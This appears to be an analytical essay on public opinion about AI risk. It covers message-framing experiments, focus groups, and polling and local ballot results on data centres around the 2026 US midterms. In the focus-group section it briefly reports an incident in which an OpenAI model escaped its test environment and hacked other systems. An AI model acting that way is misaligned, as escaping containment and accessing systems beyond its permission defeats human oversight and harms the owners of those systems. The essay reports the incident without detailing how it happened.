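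For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student tested whether frightening people about AI backfires. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI catastrophe: a frightening one, a hopeful one that stressed efforts to reduce the danger, and a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most, even though readers found it less credible than the others. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no clear difference between them, and people were more supportive if they thought regulation would work. The student wrote only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses,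 so the details may not hold up. But people did not respond to the frightening article by denying the danger, although terror management theory suggests they would.

### From belief to action

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigns to lead with present harms. The organisation's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned a trial with eight versions of the text in each of two countries, Britain and the United States.

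This is the best evidence for Seismic's advice, because it combines random assignment with a measure closer to action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which text led people to sign. A score of 14 alone also doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people more willing to act than reading nothing.

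Seismic recommends concrete harms partly because people engage with what they can relate to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested that mechanism on two other subjects. With help from an AI system, participants wrote stories about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect them personally. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, this made both dangers feel closer by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary). But it changed what people wanted the government to do much more for satellites (0.54) than for science funding (0.16). Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that satellite security is the less polarising subject. If polarisation explains the difference, making AI's dangers feel personal may work less well as the parties divide over the technology.

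Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that combined AI with economic populism increased support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. In one example, a speaker predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Such a video could win votes because viewers like the promises, without making anyone more worried about AI, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how to campaign for AI safety.

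### Making catastrophe believable

Focus groups are too small to measure how many people an argument persuades, but they can show where it fails. The research firm Engagious held two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants reacted moment by moment to a script about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants.

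The first script asked people to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

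The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Still, the failure of the executives' warnings fits AI Impacts' finding that the argument from expert opinion was the least effective of all at raising people's estimates of the risk. That argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction. One reader suggested that people lowered their estimates towards that figure, since many had started higher.

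Engagious recommends beginning with current problems, moving to the incident and then to future catastrophe, and ending with specific rules. This order combines arguments from both sides of the campaigners' dispute, starting with jobs and children but still including catastrophe. The groups also supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign for those rules may not need the extinction argument.

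### Where the findings conflict

Existential risk came last in the Seismic and Social Change Lab tests, yet texts about it raised people's sense of danger in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by the Oxford student. Most of this conflict comes from the studies measuring different things. Someone can read about extinction, come to think it more likely, and still be readier to sign a petition about a local data centre. On this evidence, Seismic is probably wrong that people dismiss the extinction argument, but may well be right that other arguments do more to get them to act. The policy being demanded also matters. The frightening article did most to raise support for a pause, which is much closer to what MIRI wants than the general regulation in Social Change Lab's petition.

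The results on jobs are harder to reconcile. Jobs came first in Seismic's American test but well behind environmental harm in Social Change Lab's British trial. The countries differed, and Seismic measured preference while Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Seismic also didn't test a message about the environment, which came first in Britain. Separating these explanations would require a trial with the same texts in both countries.

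Some tests use different measures of success. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) judged definitions of AI partly by whether they made people less likely to think of AI as sentient. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises campaigners to stress how humans shape AI at every step and to give real examples of harm to communities. This advice may help a campaign against biased software, but could make it harder to explain how an AI system might escape human control.

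Counterarguments reversed the effect in the first AI Impacts round, but the Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing many. That audience was unusually sympathetic, and Soares was there to answer each objection. The AI Impacts participants saw objections with no reply. Their situation is probably closer to that of voters, who generally hear counterarguments from well-funded opponents with no guarantee of a reply, but the round included only 40 people.

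## Whether concern becomes political pressure

A persuasive argument has little political effect if the people it persuades vote on other things. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents considered unemployment, mental health, climate change and war all more important problems than AI. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so the low ranking doesn't mean people were content with AI.

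AI also ranked well below the leading issues before the November 2026 US midterms. On 8–12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. The poll's margin of error was 3.9 percentage points.

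The pattern held after the vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) describes a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The cost of living motivated voters most, and health care, corruption, immigration and the war also mattered. Yet the same voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026). Many presumably agreed with the Democrats about AI but voted for them for other reasons.

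### One per cent or 56 per cent

Two very different figures circulated after the election. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar on 10 November that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a privacy group's notice of a press article, is headlined "56% Cite AI in Vote".

The 56% comes from NBC News's exit poll. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, while 33%, most of the 56%, chose the weaker answer, a major factor. The headline left out data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI.

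NBC's voters could give every issue a high rating. The shares calling each issue crucial or major were 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centres. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave nearly four of the five issues one of those ratings. Buchanan described AI as the "bottom option", which suggests that Cygnal's respondents picked one answer from a list. If so, Cygnal's shares could not total more than 100%, and someone who cared a great deal about prices and a fair amount about AI would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%.

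Other polls fall between these two. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October, and EconoTimes cites a Gallup poll. Lundry also cites a survey by the firm TrueDot and the AP Voter Poll. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What people said of the issue | Issue | Share |
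|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | it drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October | most important facing the country | AI data centres | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | most important in their vote | data centres | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | crucial to their vote | AI data centres | about 25% |
| Gallup, October | extremely important to their vote | data centre construction | 30% |
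| AP-NORC, October | among the most important to their vote | AI | 35% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | crucial or major factor in their vote | AI and data centres | 56% |

The share is higher when the question makes it easier to include AI alongside other issues. The polls also differ in subject, and only Cygnal and AP-NORC asked about AI without mentioning data centres.

TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". OpenAI paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point gap must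 come almost entirely from the wording. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since asking "how much" implies that there was some influence.

Even that figure depends on people knowing why they voted as they did. Very few people vote mainly on AI or data centres, according to the single-choice polls, which measure this better than the rating questions do. The rating questions show that many more people take the subject into account, but not that it changed their vote.

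### What voters did about data centres

Voters were much less equivocal when they decided on data centres directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large projects. Lundry's tracker lists 47 measures in ten states, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

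The wording mattered here too. In advisory votes that asked more or less whether people wanted data centres in their area, the side favouring restrictions averaged 81% of the vote. It averaged 51% on five measures that set up procedures, such as a town-wide vote on big developments, without mentioning data centres.

These contests don't represent the country. Some took place because opponents had already organised, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where residents collected signatures to challenge four rezonings. National polls avoid that problem and still find heavy opposition. CBS News's exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC also reported 76%, but American networks have shared exit polls, so the two figures may come from the same interviews.

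According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed data centres but still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates, as one would expect if people dislike data centres but care more about other things.

An issue can win 40 local contests and drive only 1% of votes because people vote on local measures separately. They can vote against a data centre without giving up anything else they want. When they vote for Congress, they have to choose one candidate for all issues at once, so only the issues near the top of their list are likely to affect the choice.

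### Fear of AI, or electricity bills?

Lundry thinks the midterms were about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it people could see and vote against. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% AI harms, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

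OpenAI would benefit if opposition to data centres had little to do with AI, but a survey it did not fund gives a similar picture. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults about a data centre in their community, and 65% were opposed. They describe the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, particularly water, and 15% mentioned noise and other damage to their quality of life.

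Opposition to data centres also grows as they get closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People who objected mainly to AI would have little reason to care where a data centre was located.

The argument that opposition to data centres reflects a wider unease rests mostly on what people told campaigners and pollsters. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Hearing that the buildings also support satellite navigation and Netflix did little to win them over. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily,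 a law professor at Stanford, took the complaints about bills and water seriously but argued that anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Strategists in both parties gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account, citing general fears about AI and big technology companies alongside concerns about electricity, water and farmland. On the right, The Daily Signal's *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward* calls the dispute a referendum on Big Tech.

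Both accounts are partly true, but the survey evidence favours the local one. Bills, the grid and water together make up 51% of answers in TrueDot's results, over three times the share for AI harms. Stated reasons can mislead, since someone uneasy about AI may think water is a more respectable objection to raise at a council meeting. Even so, the fears campaigners heard about were mainly lost jobs, surveillance and powerful companies. A vote against a data centre is therefore poor evidence of support for rules against existential risk.

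### Candidates and money

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI "boosters". Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) treats this as a defeat for the industry. But Republicans in Congress leaned towards boosting data centres, so any group of defeated Republicans would probably include many boosters. To show that their positions on AI hurt them, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who survived in similar seats.

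Democrats took both chambers of Congress. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) says a Democratic victory was to be expected because of high prices, the war and the usual swing against the president's party, but thinks the revolt against data centres helps explain its size. Reason agrees that data centres mattered but notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats stood out less on the issue. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to campaign on it.

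Two super PAC networks support opposite views of AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First (not the British polling firm of the same name) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

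The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores's loss is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI, though Leading the Future, which opposed him, could call it a win. People who wanted safeguards could vote for either man, and those who knew nothing about AI policy could choose on experience, endorsements or any other issue. Nobody can tell how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out. Public First's money may have gained him votes that he then lost because of Leading the Future's advertising.

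The November results are also hard to interpret. According to a tally of the closest races that Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", but her advertisements also accused Graham of neglecting living costs and following the president's orders. If Republicans backed by opposing networks lost in the same bad year for their party, the networks' views on AI are unlikely to be the main reason.

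Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, so viewers would often not have known it was at stake. Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats, where money could hardly change the outcome. To isolate the effect of voters' views on AI, a campaign would need to run advertisements about AI in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere.

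### How officials responded

The best evidence that officials respond to opinion again concerns data centres. William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, had not planned to campaign against them but made the issue central to his platform because voters kept raising it, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In August a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points.

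Mamo told the webinar that two governors, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had also grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. Abbott still lost, to a Democrat who promised to halt new approvals. PBS News reports that some governors elsewhere stopped offering new data centres a sales tax exemption, and that some states tried to make them pay for their own electricity supply or use less water. Those steps also save public money and protect the grid, so public anger may not have been the only cause.

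The trend had begun a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's governorship after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" towards the grid. In Georgia, two Democrats, one of whom had attacked "sweetheart deals" for technology firms, unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity rates. By August 2026, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

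Officials have done much less about advanced AI itself. Congress had not passed a law to regulate it by 30 October, when *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) was published. The article reported a survey in which 58% of voters opposed building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The defeat of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht credits partly to public sympathy, left states free to act but created no new rule. Some politicians now ask for much more. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He tied AI to jobs and affordability, much as Seismic would advise.

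### Can voters punish inaction?

Advocates can reply to the sceptics that voters may punish politicians over an issue they rarely rank first. A small number of people who care intensely can decide a close race. Politicians who cannot tell how many such people there are may concede to them before the election.

As a rough estimate, suppose that 3% of Ohio voters put data centres first, as in the national polls. If all of them had switched from Husted to Brown for that reason, the margin would have moved by six points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That would be just enough to account for Brown's win. But many of them would have voted for Brown anyway. If a third switched, the margin moved by two points, which is enough to decide a very close race but not this one.

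The second part fits the record better. Candidates and governors changed their positions on data centres when few voters ranked the issue first, and before anyone could know how many votes it would change. Public pressure can therefore work even when an issue is not voters' top priority, contrary to the strongest version of the sceptics' case.

Data centres are easier to campaign against than the wider risks of AI, though. A planned building has an address and a date for the council vote, and the people who live near it have the kind of personal stake that leads people to act. Residents can also win by stopping a project, whereas campaigners against existential risk need legislators to write and enforce new rules. When no rule appears, voters can hardly tell which representative is to blame. In 2026 voters punished politicians mostly for supporting visible projects, and there is no clear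 case on record of a politician losing office for failing to regulate advanced AI.

The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda. But most of the pressure they document comes from opposition to data centres, and Congress could relieve much of it with rules on electricity and water that do not regulate AI models.
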